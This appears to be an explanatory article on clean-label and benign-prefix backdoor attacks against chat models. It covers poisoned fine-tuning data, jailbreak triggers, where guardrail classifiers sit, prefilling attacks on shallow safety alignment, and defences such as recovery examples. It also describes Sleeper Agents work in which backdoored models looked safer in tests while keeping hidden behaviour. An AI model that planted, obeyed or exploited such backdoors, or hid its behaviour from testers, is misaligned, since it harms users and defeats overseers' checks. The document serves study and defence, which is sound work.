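# Clean-label backdoor attacks that elicit harmful output through benign prefixes

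## Fine-tuning, backdoors and guardrail classifiers

A clean-label backdoor attack tampers with a language model using only training examples that look correct and harmless. The attacker adds examples that tie a trigger (a particular word, phrase or token string) to a fixed, agreeable opening of the answer. Someone who later puts the trigger into a harmful request may get that same opening, followed by the harmful answer the model would otherwise have refused. *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks on LLMs* (Kong, Fang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on four openly available models. A common defense against bad training data is a second model that removes harmful text. The training data in this attack contain no harmful text, so whether a second model helps at all depends on where in the system it is placed.

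### How a model learns to answer and to refuse

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large amount of text, much of it from the public web. The pretrained model continues text fluently but has no consistent tendency to answer questions or refuse them. Instruction and safety fine-tuning then turn it into a helpful and harmless assistant, as Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) describe in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

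Supervised fine-tuning is further training on pairs of prompts and wanted answers. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for the company's customers, describes it as supplying examples of correct responses to steer a model's behaviour. The procedure underneath is simple. For a prompt c and a wanted answer made of the tokens r₁, r₂, … r_T, training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so as to make this quantity small:

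−[log p(r₁ | c) + log p(r₂ | c, r₁) + … + log p(r_T | c, r₁, …, r_T₋₁)]

Each p is the probability that the model gives to the next token of the target answer, given the prompt and the answer so far. The total shrinks as the target answer becomes more likely. The formula doesn't represent why the answer is a good one. If a certain phrase in the prompt regularly appears with a certain opening in the answer, the model can learn that association, whether or not the people running the training intended it.

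Refusal training can use the same procedure, with harmful requests as the prompts and refusals as the wanted answers. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, treats both following instructions and rejecting harmful requests as patterns that a model acquires from such pairs. Refusal is therefore a learned tendency that later training can weaken. A small number of pairs can change how a model behaves. OpenAI accepts training files with as few as ten examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100.

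### Who supplies the examples

AI companies often gather fine-tuning data from outside contractors. Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) names Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing among the firms that recruit bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors for this work. Their submissions are hard to check. Futurism, drawing on internal documents obtained by the magazine Inc., described a Scale AI programme for training Google's systems in 2023 and 2024. Contributors flooded it with gibberish, false statements and machine-written text, and in many cases still got paid. This was spam rather than sabotage, but a review process that lets gibberish through would be unlikely to catch a fluent, accurate answer to a question containing one odd phrase.

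Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker could infiltrate such a workforce, but say researchers have studied how feasible this is much less than how feasible it is to tamper with the public web.

Attackers can get poisoned data into training more easily through public datasets, since anyone can publish one. The fine-tuning survey describes organisations that rely on crowdsourced and open-source contributions that they struggle to vet. The realistic case in *PoisonForge* (2026), a data-poisoning benchmark, is a practitioner who downloads an unverified dataset from a repository such as Hugging Face and trains on it.

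Customers of fine-tuning services upload a file of their own examples and get back a modified version of the provider's model. The customer may be the attacker, or may be an honest business passing on a poisoned public dataset. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had not used it before on May 7, 2026, and active customers can create new jobs only until January 6, 2027, but Microsoft has extended training on two GPT-4o models for its existing customers. Anyone with suitable hardware can also fine-tune an open-weight model, whose weights are free to download, without a provider monitoring the process.

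### What counts as a backdoor

A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) turns this into two testable conditions for a given set of prompts, such as harmful requests, and a given bad behaviour, such as complying with them. The behaviour must occur at a rate of at least α with the trigger and at most λ without it, where α is much larger than λ.

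In a jailbreak backdoor, the bad behaviour is answering harmful requests that the model would otherwise refuse. The two rates are then the attack success rate (ASR) with and without the trigger. ASR is the share of harmful test prompts that get a harmful answer.

An invented example shows why it is necessary to test both with and without the trigger. A tester sends a model 100 harmful requests and gets 4 harmful answers, then adds the trigger to the same requests and gets 80. This model has a backdoor. A second model gives 80 harmful answers with the trigger and 78 without it. Reporting only the results with the trigger would make the two attacks look equally effective, even though the trigger has almost no effect on the second model. That model has lost its safety training and will probably answer a harmful request with or without the trigger. This is a serious fault, but it is not a backdoor,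 and a tester will find it within minutes.

Real attacks have produced models damaged in this way. Kong and colleagues found that older methods, which put openly harmful questions and answers into the training data, could push the ASR above 70% on requests without a trigger. Shen and colleagues built a jailbreak backdoor to test their defence, and its rates were 79.39% with the trigger and 14.50% without it. The gap is wide enough to call this a backdoor, though about one harmful request in seven still succeeded without the trigger. Their definition fixes no values for α and λ, so how low the rate without the trigger must be is a matter of judgement. Judging this fairly also requires the rate for the same model after fine-tuning on clean data alone.

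Researchers also define success differently. Shen and colleagues give a formal example in which any response other than a refusal counts as success, while a stricter test would check whether the answer contains anything harmful. Souly and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify answers as compliance or refusal. They also tested prompts containing a phrase similar, but not identical, to the trigger to see how precisely the backdoor responded to the real one.

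The low rate without the trigger keeps the attack hidden. OpenAI tests each fine-tuned model in 13 categories of harm and blocks it from deployment if too many examples in a category fail. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a similar step, in which the company simulates a conversation with the finished model and looks for harmful output. Either test should stop the invented model with a rate of 78%, but the one with a rate of 4% may well pass, because the testers do not know the trigger and have no reason to type it. Shen and colleagues make the general point that tests without the trigger rarely set off a backdoor and so give false assurance.

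### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A guardrail classifier is a separate model that scores text for harmful content so that it can be removed or blocked. Many are fine-tuned language models. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes several, including Llama Guard, which Meta made from Llama 2, and WildGuard, which checks users' queries for malicious intent and checks responses for safety risks and refusals. *GLiGuard* (2026) introduces a newer and much smaller classifier that covers both prompts and responses in a single pass.

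*GSPR* (2025) formally defines a guardrail classifier's input as either a prompt alone or a prompt together with its answer. The classifier needs the prompt to judge an answer such as "Yes, but double the amount for an adult", which could come from a cookery lesson or from a poisoning.

Many guardrail classifiers output a number. The classifiers in *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) end in a sigmoid, a function that maps any value into the range between 0 and 1. A score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of harm only if about 70% of the texts with that score are harmful, which is not true of many classifiers. To use the scores, someone also has to choose a threshold above which the system acts.

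In another invented example, a classifier scores 1,000 texts, of which 100 are harmful. At a threshold of 0.5, it misses 10 harmful texts and wrongly flags 18 of the 900 harmless ones. At 0.1, it misses only 1 harmful text but wrongly flags 135 harmless ones, so more than half of the texts it flags are harmless. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error unless every harmful text scores higher than every harmless one.

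*Beyond Red-Teaming* gives two ways to choose a threshold. The first is to maximise the share of harmful texts caught plus the share of harmless texts let through. In the invented case, this favours 0.5, with 0.90 + 0.98 = 1.88 against 0.99 + 0.85 = 1.84. The second is to set the threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful text, so that the classifier catches every harmful text in the dataset. A new harmful text could still score lower and be missed.

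A threshold may also work well on one collection of texts but poorly on another. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares a new classifier, LLaDA-Guard, with existing ones. Qwen3Guard was the best on average at ranking harmful texts above harmless ones, but at a fixed threshold it did worse than LLaDA-Guard on prompts from two of the test sets. In a separate test on harmless texts containing suspicious-looking words, Qwen3Guard and two other classifiers became more likely to raise false alarms as the number of such words increased.

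People who run fine-tuning services cannot just set the threshold very low, because the false alarms would block customers with legitimate data. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, a question on a Microsoft forum, Ayala (2025) asked how to adjust a check that had rejected a training job over violent content. The organisation needed the flagged examples to build its own classifier. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes a training file that was refused even though OpenAI's moderation model had flagged nothing in it, even at a threshold of 0.001.

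### Three places to put a classifier

The same guardrail classifier can screen training data, incoming prompts or the model's answers. It checks different text in each case, so the meaning of the claim that an attack "evades the guardrail" depends on where the classifier is used.

| Place | What the classifier takes in | What follows if it flags the text | What "evades the guardrail" means |
|---|---|---|---|
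| Training data | The prompts and answers in the fine-tuning set | The provider drops the example or refuses the job | The poisoned examples stay in the set |
| Incoming prompts | The user's request, with the trigger if it is there | The user gets a standard refusal | The harmful request reaches the model |
| Answers | The model's answer, usually with the prompt | The system withholds the answer or generates a new one | The harmful answer reaches the user |

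Microsoft's service is an example of the first arrangement. Before training starts, a classifier checks the customer's data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and the job fails if anything exceeds a severity threshold, which customers cannot change. This is a sensible defence against poisoned examples that are openly harmful, but a clean-label example correctly gets a low score because its text is harmless. Lowering the threshold would mainly reject more of the customer's good data, and would catch poisoned examples only by luck.

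The attacker is in a much weaker position against a classifier that screens prompts. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) describes the usual design, in which the classifier examines each query first and the system returns a standard refusal to unsafe queries and passes the rest to the model. To use a jailbreak backdoor, someone has to send a harmful request along with the trigger, so the classifier examines both. The trigger might lower the classifier's score, but that has to be tested by experiment, and the harmlessness of the training data has no bearing on it. Filtering prompts also has a drawback, because it blocks a query before the model can give the fuller, better-explained refusal that the medical benchmark rewards.

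An output classifier checks the harmful text itself. *GSPR* describes a system that rejects an unsafe answer and has the model generate another. If the model is backdoored, the second attempt starts from the same prompt and trigger, so it may be no better than the first, and an outright refusal would be safer. OpenAI and Microsoft also check a fine-tuned model's answers when they test it, but only the answers to their own test prompts, whereas a classifier in daily use checks the answers to whatever users send, including the few users who know the trigger.

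Kong and colleagues report that their attack succeeded despite a guardrail that filtered the training data. This is evidence that poisoned examples can survive that filter, but not that a harmful request would get past a classifier that screens prompts, or a harmful answer past one that screens answers.

The distinction also affects the measured ASR. Suppose the invented model has an ASR of 80% and the filter on its training data caught nothing. Out of 100 harmful requests that carry the trigger, a prompt classifier stops 90. The model answers 8 of the remaining 10 harmfully, and an answer classifier stops 6 of those, so two harmful answers reach the user. Testers would correctly report an ASR of 80% for the model alone and 2% for the whole service. Anyone who downloads the model and runs it without a classifier would also see the 80% rate. The real rate for the service would probably be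 higher than in this example, since a request obscure enough to get past the first classifier may well produce an answer that gets past the second.

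## Clean-label poisoning and jailbreak backdoors, 2021 to 2024

In 2025, Kong and colleagues demonstrated an attack that combines two ideas researchers had developed separately. The first is that a poisoned example can carry a correct label, an idea that came from work on image classifiers and reached text classifiers in 2021. The second, from 2023, is that a trigger can switch off a chat model's refusals. The early jailbreak backdoors did not try to use correct labels, and this was visible in their training data.

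### Why a correct label hides a poisoned example

A classifier assigns each input a label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. The standard way to backdoor one is to take some negative reviews, insert a trigger and relabel them as positive. A model trained on enough of these learns to treat the trigger as a sign of a positive review. The attacker can then add the trigger to any negative review to get it labeled positive. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) calls these attacks dirty-label.

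The wrong labels make these examples fairly easy to find. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to check a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of them poisoned. For each image x with label y, they computed the loss, −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability the classifier gives that label. A frog labelled "bird" gets a high loss. The 300 or so images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones, whereas a random sample of 300 would contain fewer than one on average. A reviewer who finds even a few of them can see the trigger and search for the rest.

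An attack is label-consistent, in their definition, if every poisoned example appears correctly labelled to a human. In the film-review case, the attacker adds the trigger to reviews that are already positive and keeps their labels. Because the labels match the content, the loss is low and a human reviewer agrees with them. The trigger is the only remaining evidence, and the reviewer doesn't know what it looks like. Earlier researchers had called poisoned examples of this kind "plausible", "defensible" or "clean-label", and "clean-label" became the usual term.

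A correct label also makes the attack weaker, because training corrects a model in proportion to its error. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the correction to the labelled class's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that class. Suppose a model gives a 98% probability that a review is positive. The correction is 0.02 if the review is labelled positive and 0.98, or 49 times as large, if it is labelled negative. The mislabelled example pushes the model to rely on some feature that predicts the wrong label, and the trigger is the obvious candidate. The correctly labelled example needs almost no correction, so the model can fit it without using the trigger.

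Turner and colleagues confirmed this by adding a trigger only to images that already belonged to the target class. Even with 25% poisoning, the attack's success rate exceeded 50% for only one class. The attack worked much better when they also altered the images to be harder for a classifier to recognise, while keeping the right object recognisable to a person.

*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes the same trade-off across later work on images, where clean-label attacks need more poisoned data and still succeed less often. The trade-off does not always hold, since the computer vision survey cites a clean-label attack from 2023 that succeeded at very small poisoning rates.

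### Three attacks on text classifiers

Text is harder to alter discreetly than an image, because a changed word is visible and a slightly changed pixel is not. The first clean-label attack on text, described by Gan, Li and colleagues (2021) in *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels*, avoided this problem by using no trigger. They chose a target sentence that they wanted a classifier to get wrong, then looked for training sentences that belonged to the class they wanted it to choose and that the model represented similarly to the target. They swapped in synonyms to bring these representations closer to the target's, while keeping the sentences fluent and their labels correct. A model trained on the altered sentences tends to put the target in the same class as them.

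The attack targeted classifiers built from BERT, a small language model. It succeeded in 98.0% of attempts on SST-2 (sentences from film reviews), 99.0% on a set of offensive posts and 92.8% on news topics. Accuracy on ordinary SST-2 sentences fell from 92.3% to 89.7%. Human annotators judged 99% to 100% of the poisoned examples to be correctly labeled.

About 40 poisoned examples were enough on SST-2, but they change the answer for only one sentence, and an attacker would need to do more work for a second target. The result therefore doesn't clearly contradict the claim that clean-label attacks need more data. The attack also isn't a backdoor in the sense used here, despite the paper's title, because nothing in the input activates the behaviour.

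*KALLIMA* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2022) brought back the trigger so that one set of poisoned examples would work on any input. The method adapts the idea of making images harder to classify to text. It changes a few words in correctly labelled examples, keeping their meaning but making a classifier less sure of the label, and then adds the trigger.

Their experiments also measure how much correct labels lower the attack success rate (ASR), which for a classifier is the share of triggered test inputs that get the attacker's label. They poisoned 10% of the positive reviews in SST-2, which is 5% of the training set or roughly 350 sentences. With a rare word as the trigger, mislabelled examples gave an ASR of 100%. Correctly labelled examples gave 56.21%, and the reworded ones raised it to 98.79%.

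The gap was much smaller for other triggers. When the trigger was a whole inserted sentence, correctly labelled examples reached 95.33% without any rewording. A model can apparently learn a conspicuous trigger even when it could mostly predict the label without it, so how much correct labels weaken the attack depends on how much the trigger stands out.

*Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (You, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) presented the third attack, LLMBkd, whose trigger is a style of writing that stands out to a model without looking like an insertion. A large language model rewrites ordinary training texts in the chosen style, ensuring that the content fits the label. With poisoned examples equal to 1% of the SST-2 training data, or about 70 sentences, the most effective style in the main comparison reached an ASR of 92.0%, compared with 6.9% to 26.6% for older attacks under the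 same clean-label restriction. A more commonplace style reached only 26.1%, so the rewriting alone does not explain the result. The style has to differ from the rest of the data, but as You et al. acknowledge, a distinctive style is also easier to spot as an outlier.

The LLMBkd tests with human readers are useful to anyone who relies on manual review. Five graduate students labelled examples from the two LLMBkd styles, and their majority verdict matched the intended label for 98 out of 100 in one style and all 100 in the other, compared with 97 for the original sentences. The poisoned data was therefore labelled at least as clearly as the real data. In an earlier trial on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, the majority verdict was right for just 103 of 199 original sentences. Such reviewers would miss a mislabelled example as readily as a clean-label one.

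Many defences at the time looked for a mismatch between text and label, and You and colleagues found existing defences largely ineffective. One exception was a defence that groups training examples by their internal representations and discards the outliers. It cut the attack success rate of the strongest style on news topics from 99.9% to 17.6%.

Their own defence, REACT, breaks the association between style and label by retraining the classifier with added examples that have the attacker's style but a different label. It reduced the attack success rate of the same style from 99.9% to 4.8% on a set of abusive posts, but only from 96.7% to 50.7% on SST-2. It also leaves most of the problem unsolved, because the defender must first detect the attack and identify the style.

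### From wrong labels to harmful answers

A backdoored classifier can only choose a wrong label from a fixed list, but a chat model writes free text, so an attacker can pursue a broader goal, such as making it comply with any harmful request. Rando and Tramèr (2023) set out to build such a backdoor in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. Earlier attacks on language models mostly had narrow goals, such as making a model speak badly of one named person or company.

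They attacked reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of making models helpful and harmless. An annotator writes a prompt, sees two answers and marks the better one. The developer uses these choices to train a separate reward model that scores answers, then adjusts the chat model so that its answers score highly.

The attacker in this scenario is one of the annotators, who writes harmful prompts containing a trigger and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. If r(p, x) is the reward for answer x to prompt p, the poisoned reward model should satisfy two conditions:

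r(p, safe) > r(p, harmful)

r(p + trigger, safe) < r(p + trigger, harmful)

Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack by altering part of a public dataset from Anthropic and training Llama 2 models on it. The reward model was easy to corrupt. Without poisoning, the smaller version preferred the safer answer in about 73% of test pairs, with or without the trigger. Poisoning 0.5% of the data lowered this to 42.5% with the trigger, but the rate without it was 74.5%, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem. At 5% poisoning, the rate with the trigger fell to 28.2%, meaning the model preferred the harmful answer in most pairs.

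The chat model was much harder to corrupt, because an annotator chooses between answers but does not write them, and the attacker has no control over what the model generates in the last stage of training. Rando and Tramèr had to poison about 5% of the data, or some 2,100 comparisons, before the backdoor appeared reliably, and they thought this was probably impractical for a real attacker. Poisoning 3% was enough when they trained for longer or restricted the attack to one harmful topic. They assumed throughout that nobody checked the annotators' choices.

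They also tried supervised fine-tuning alone on the same poisoned data, and the backdoor didn't extend to new kinds of request. They concluded that the backdoor generalized because of reinforcement learning. Later results make this doubtful, because several teams have since produced jailbreak backdoors with supervised fine-tuning, although they usually test on requests that resemble those in training.

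### Persistence and comparison

Safety training, which normally comes late in a model's development, can fail to remove a backdoor planted earlier. Hubinger and colleagues tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by training models to have hidden bad behaviour and then putting them through standard safety training. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to respond to them. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so the model looked safer in tests while the backdoor remained.

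These were not jailbreak backdoors in the strict sense. One of them made the model write harmful code in response to an ordinary request, as Li, Huang and colleagues note in *BackdoorLLM* (2024). The experimenters who planted the backdoors had full control of the training, so their study doesn't show how easily an outsider could plant one. It does show that putting a model through safety training is weak evidence that a backdoor is gone.

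By 2024, researchers had developed many attacks but had tested them on different models with different measures. BackdoorLLM is a benchmark for comparing them, with more than 200 experiments across eight attack methods. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on hidden behaviour in AI models, counts it among the first such benchmarks for language models. To test jailbreaking, Li and colleagues fine-tuned each model on harmful requests that contained a trigger and were paired with harmful answers. The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR) over five such attacks, next to that of the original model.

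| Model | Original model | Poisoned, without trigger | Poisoned, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 21.05% | 33.26% | 84.24% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 10.53% | 10.34% | 89.83% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 34.12% | 36.00% | 84.39% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 84.47% | 57.63% | 88.88% |

The poisoned Llama-2-13B behaves like the original model until the trigger appears, as is typical of a backdoor. The Mistral result is more unusual. The original Mistral already answered 84.47% of the harmful requests, and the poisoned model with the trigger answered only about four percentage points more. The poisoned model's rates with and without the trigger still differ by 31 points, mainly because fine-tuning made it refuse more often when the trigger was absent. Comparing only the last two columns therefore overstates how much the attack increased harmful output.

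Li and colleagues also tried six ways of removing or suppressing the backdoor in Llama-2-7B. Five of them left the average attack success rate with the trigger between 83% and 86%, about where it had been. The sixth, CleanGen, replaces suspicious tokens as the model writes, and lowered the rate to 42.22%. Against a different backdoor, which made the model refuse harmless requests with a set phrase, CleanGen lowered it to 0.09%. Li and colleagues suggest that a fixed output is easier for a defence to detect than harmful answers, which vary with the question. An attack that works through a benign prefix falls between the two, since the response has a fixed opening but varies after that.

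### What the poisoned data gives away

All of these chat-model attacks put the bad behaviour into the training data, since the direct way to teach harmful answers through supervised fine-tuning is to supply examples of them. A reviewer or a guardrail classifier can then recognise a poisoned example by its content, without knowing the trigger or suspecting a backdoor. When Kong and colleagues ran a guardrail classifier over such data before training, the older attacks largely stopped working.

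Poisoned human feedback is less obvious. Rando and Tramèr point out that RLHF data is supposed to contain harmful prompts and answers, because the model has to learn which answers to avoid. Removing every harmful text would destroy the dataset. The sign of an attack is a reversed preference, where an annotator has marked the plainly worse answer as better. This is a wrong label, like a frog labelled "bird" in an image dataset, and a second annotator who ranked the same answers independently would have a good chance of noticing it. In the dataset Rando and Tramèr used, however, the same person wrote the prompt and ranked the answers.

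This evidence made data filtering look like a reasonable defense against jailbreak backdoors for companies that fine-tune their own models or sell fine-tuning as a service. It doesn't help someone who downloads a finished model and never sees its training data.

### Two meanings of "clean-label"

In classification, a clean-label example keeps its true label, however unpleasant its text. For example, an abusive post that contains a trigger and is labeled "abusive" is clean-label, but a content filter would still flag it.

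A chat model has no list of labels, and most questions have many good answers, so when researchers applied the term "clean-label" to these models, it came to mean that the answer contains nothing harmful. Kong and colleagues use "clean data" and "harmless data" to describe their own method. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) argue for a separate term, "benign-label", for attacks that deliberately replace the original label or answer with a safe and cooperative one. They reserve "clean-label" for attacks that leave the original unchanged.

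A correct label gets a poisoned example past a search for mismatched labels, while a harmless answer gets it past a content filter. An example can easily have one property without the other. In the main experiments of Tan and colleagues, harmful requests are paired with short, agreeable replies. These replies contain nothing harmful, but they are wrong because a safe model would have refused. A reviewer who checked whether each answer suited its request could catch them.

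Moving from classification to text generation probably also removes a handicap of clean-label attacks. In classification, the text of a positive review already predicts the label "positive", so the trigger adds little. In generation, an ordinary question does not predict that the answer will open with one particular phrase. If that phrase regularly appears when the trigger does, the trigger is the best available predictor of it, and training strongly encourages the model to learn the association.

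From here on, "clean-label" has its chat-model meaning and still requires a correct answer. Kong and colleagues' examples meet this condition because they pair harmless questions with proper answers. "Benign-label" is more exact when the answer is harmless but doesn't suit the request.

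## How a harmless opening can lead to a harmful answer, 2024 to 2025

Kong and colleagues' poisoned examples teach a model only how to begin an answer. The attack therefore works only if a model that has begun agreeably tends to continue, even when it would normally refuse the request. About a year earlier, Qi, Panda and colleagues had found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) that chat models often continue in this way, because their safety training acts mostly on the first few words.

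### Safety training that fades after a few words

Qi and colleagues compared two openly available chat models, from the Llama 2 and Gemma families, with the pretrained models they were built on. Given 330 harmful requests, the Llama chat model began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the Gemma chat model began 96.7% of its responses with "I am unable".

Pretrained Llama and Gemma models, which had no safety training, were made to start their answers with a refusal phrase and then continue freely. The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama, depending on the phrase, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma. Text that opens with a refusal rarely goes on to comply, and the models had already learned this pattern from ordinary writing. Safety training could therefore make a model look safe just by making the opening words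 of a refusal more likely.

They then checked whether real safety training takes this shortcut. They gave the chat model and the pretrained model the same harmful answers and compared their predictions for each next token, using a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = Σ p_chat(v) · log [p_chat(v) / p_base(v)]

The sum runs over every token v that the models could produce, and D is 0 when the predictions are identical. Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, one that starts a refusal and one that doesn't. If the pretrained model gives the refusal token a probability of 10% and the chat model gives it 99%, D is about 2.2. If the probabilities are 50% and 55%, D is only 0.005.

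In both model families, D was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. Once a harmful answer had begun, the chat model's predictions were close to those of a model with no safety training.

Some systems let a user write the first words of the model's answer, which is called prefilling. Without prefilling, the Llama chat model almost never gave harmful answers to harmful requests. When Qi and colleagues prefilled the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, the model answered harmfully in 42.1% of cases, and with 40 tokens it did so in 57.0%. It still avoided a harmful answer in more than 40% of cases, so its safety training had some effect beyond the opening.

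They named this problem shallow safety alignment. The probability of a harmful answer h, made of the tokens h₁, h₂ and so on, to a request x can be split in two:

p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

Training can bring the product close to zero by making h₁ very unlikely, without lowering the other factor. A tester who sends harmful requests and reads the answers sees only the product, and will conclude that the model is safe. But if an attacker can get the model past h₁, the rest of the harmful answer is as likely as it was before training.

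### Why training leaves the rest of the answer alone

Qi and colleagues suggest that the usual training methods almost never train a model to stop partway through a harmful answer. People who write example answers for supervised fine-tuning don't naturally write one that starts to help with a crime and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own answers. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalised for continuing one.

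*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation for why safety training mainly affects the first words of a refusal. Training corrects a model in proportion to its error. A pretrained model assigns low probability to the first words of a refusal, so they produce a large correction. After "I cannot", the rest of the refusal is fairly predictable and produces a much smaller correction. The paper proves that if the later words are almost certain, training barely changes the model's predictions at those positions.

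Real refusals are less predictable than Lyu and colleagues assume in their proof. When they measured two pretrained Llama models, the probability of the next word in a refusal rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5, which they describe as support for a softer version of their assumption. The same rise occurred in harmful answers. A pretrained model tends to continue whichever kind of answer it has started, and benign-prefix attacks exploit this tendency.

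In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) also argue that the training signal weakens later in an answer, but they give a different reason, which is compatible with the earlier explanation. They argue that early words affect the prediction of every later word, so training adjusts the early words more strongly.

Bach and colleagues look for signs of incomplete training in tokens to which the pretrained model gives a higher probability than the chat model does. This is weak evidence, because probabilities sum to 1, so any two models that differ must have some tokens of this kind. Most of those they found were punctuation, formatting and common words. Stronger evidence comes from penalising these tokens while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was writing, which cut its attack success rate after a short prefilled opening from 47.5% to 0.2%.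 Most scores on general benchmarks changed by no more than two percentage points. The penalty requires running the pretrained model alongside the chat model, so they also developed a training method based on the same idea, and report that it reduced attack success by 48% to 98%.

### Recovery examples and protected openings

Qi and colleagues proposed two remedies. The first was to train the model to refuse even after a harmful answer has begun, which ordinary refusal examples don't teach. Each of these "safety recovery examples" consists of a harmful request, the first part of a harmful answer, and then a refusal, so the answer reads oddly, changing direction mid-sentence. Mixing in ordinary harmless examples kept the model useful.

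After retraining, the attack success rate against the Llama chat model fell from 42.1% to 2.8% with 5 prefilled tokens, and from 57.0% to 4.5% with 40. Prompts optimised to break its refusals succeeded 18.4% of the time, down from 36.5%. An attack that varied the settings used to generate answers succeeded 1.0% of the time on one set of requests, down from 84.3%. The model's score on a test of general helpfulness dropped slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. It remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on openly harmful data.

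The other remedy is for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. It limits how far fine-tuning can change the opening words of an answer. Each token's usual correction is multiplied by a weight:

w = 2 / [1 + (p_new / p_old)^β]

Here p_old is the token's probability under the original model, p_new is its probability after some fine-tuning, and β sets how strict the limit is. The weight is 1 at the start of fine-tuning and shrinks as p_new rises above p_old. Qi and colleagues made β large for the opening tokens and small for the rest. With their values, once a token's probability has tripled, the weight falls to 0.2 for the second to fifth tokens but only to about 0.95 for later tokens.

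This limit also weakened a jailbreak backdoor made with openly harmful examples. With the trigger, the Llama model's attack success rate (ASR) was 90.9% after normal fine-tuning and 10.9% with the limit. For Gemma, it fell from 82.3% to 1.9%. Harmless data with no trigger can also erode a model's refusals. Fine-tuning Llama to summarise conversations raised its ASR from 1.5% to 23.4% normally, but only to 3.2% with the limit. The limit usually had little effect on legitimate customers' results, although Llama's accuracy on school mathematics problems was 37.4% with it, compared with 41.7% after normal fine-tuning.

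A company could apply this limit without identifying any poisoned examples, which makes it attractive against clean-label data. However, the backdoor in the test was easier to restrain because it taught the model to comply with harmful requests, a large departure from its original behaviour. Answering a harmless question with an agreeable opening is a much smaller departure, so the limit may restrain it less.

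### Whether deeper refusal training holds

Later researchers confirmed that recovery examples help, but found that the protection weakens further into a harmful answer and is easy to lose. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) prefilled much longer stretches of harmful text. After 500 tokens, the original Gemma-2-9B chat model refused in 0% to 1.3% of cases across four sets of harmful requests. A version trained with recovery examples did much better, but still refused in only 47.0% to 61.3%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the training only moves the point of failure further into the answer.

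The experiment on further fine-tuning matters more for backdoors. The recovery-trained Gemma model refused about 90% of the time after 100 tokens of harmful text. After 50 steps of fine-tuning on a standard set of harmless instructions, it refused only 10% of the time. If a company sells fine-tuning for a recovery-trained model, an honest customer may therefore remove most of the protection by training on harmless data.

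The model's ability to recognise harm lasted much better. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations, and after 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning the classifier still identified more than 99% of the harmful continuations. The fine-tuned model evidently still represented the text as harmful but no longer refused.

Lyu and colleagues tested a different weakness by letting a model begin a refusal, inserting a fragment of a harmful answer, and having the model continue from there. They compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat, each with a different kind of extra safety training. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for harmful fragments of 25 and 100 tokens.

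| Extra training | Harmful opening, 25 tokens | Harmful opening, 100 tokens | Fragment inside a refusal, 25 tokens | Fragment inside a refusal, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Recovery from harmful openings | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Recovery from fragments anywhere | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

More training on ordinary refusals left the model with almost no protection in either test. Recovery training worked best in the situation it covered. Training on fragments throughout the answer worked best overall for this model, but on Gemma-2-9B it did worse against harmful openings than Qi and colleagues' method. Its attack success rate there was 13.8% to 29.2%, compared with 7.1% to 22.6% for theirs. The results for openings are more relevant to a backdoor that works through a benign prefix, because the trigger controls how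 the answer starts.

Researchers have since tried to spread the effect of safety training more evenly across an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how much less likely each token of an unsafe answer is after training. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, a baseline method lowered the log-probability by 3.3 on average, and training in stages lowered it by 9.0. If these are natural logarithms, a typical unsafe token became about 27 times less likely with the baseline and about 8,100 times less likely with the staged method. Even the baseline affected tokens well past the opening, so the "shallowness" of safety training is a matter of degree.

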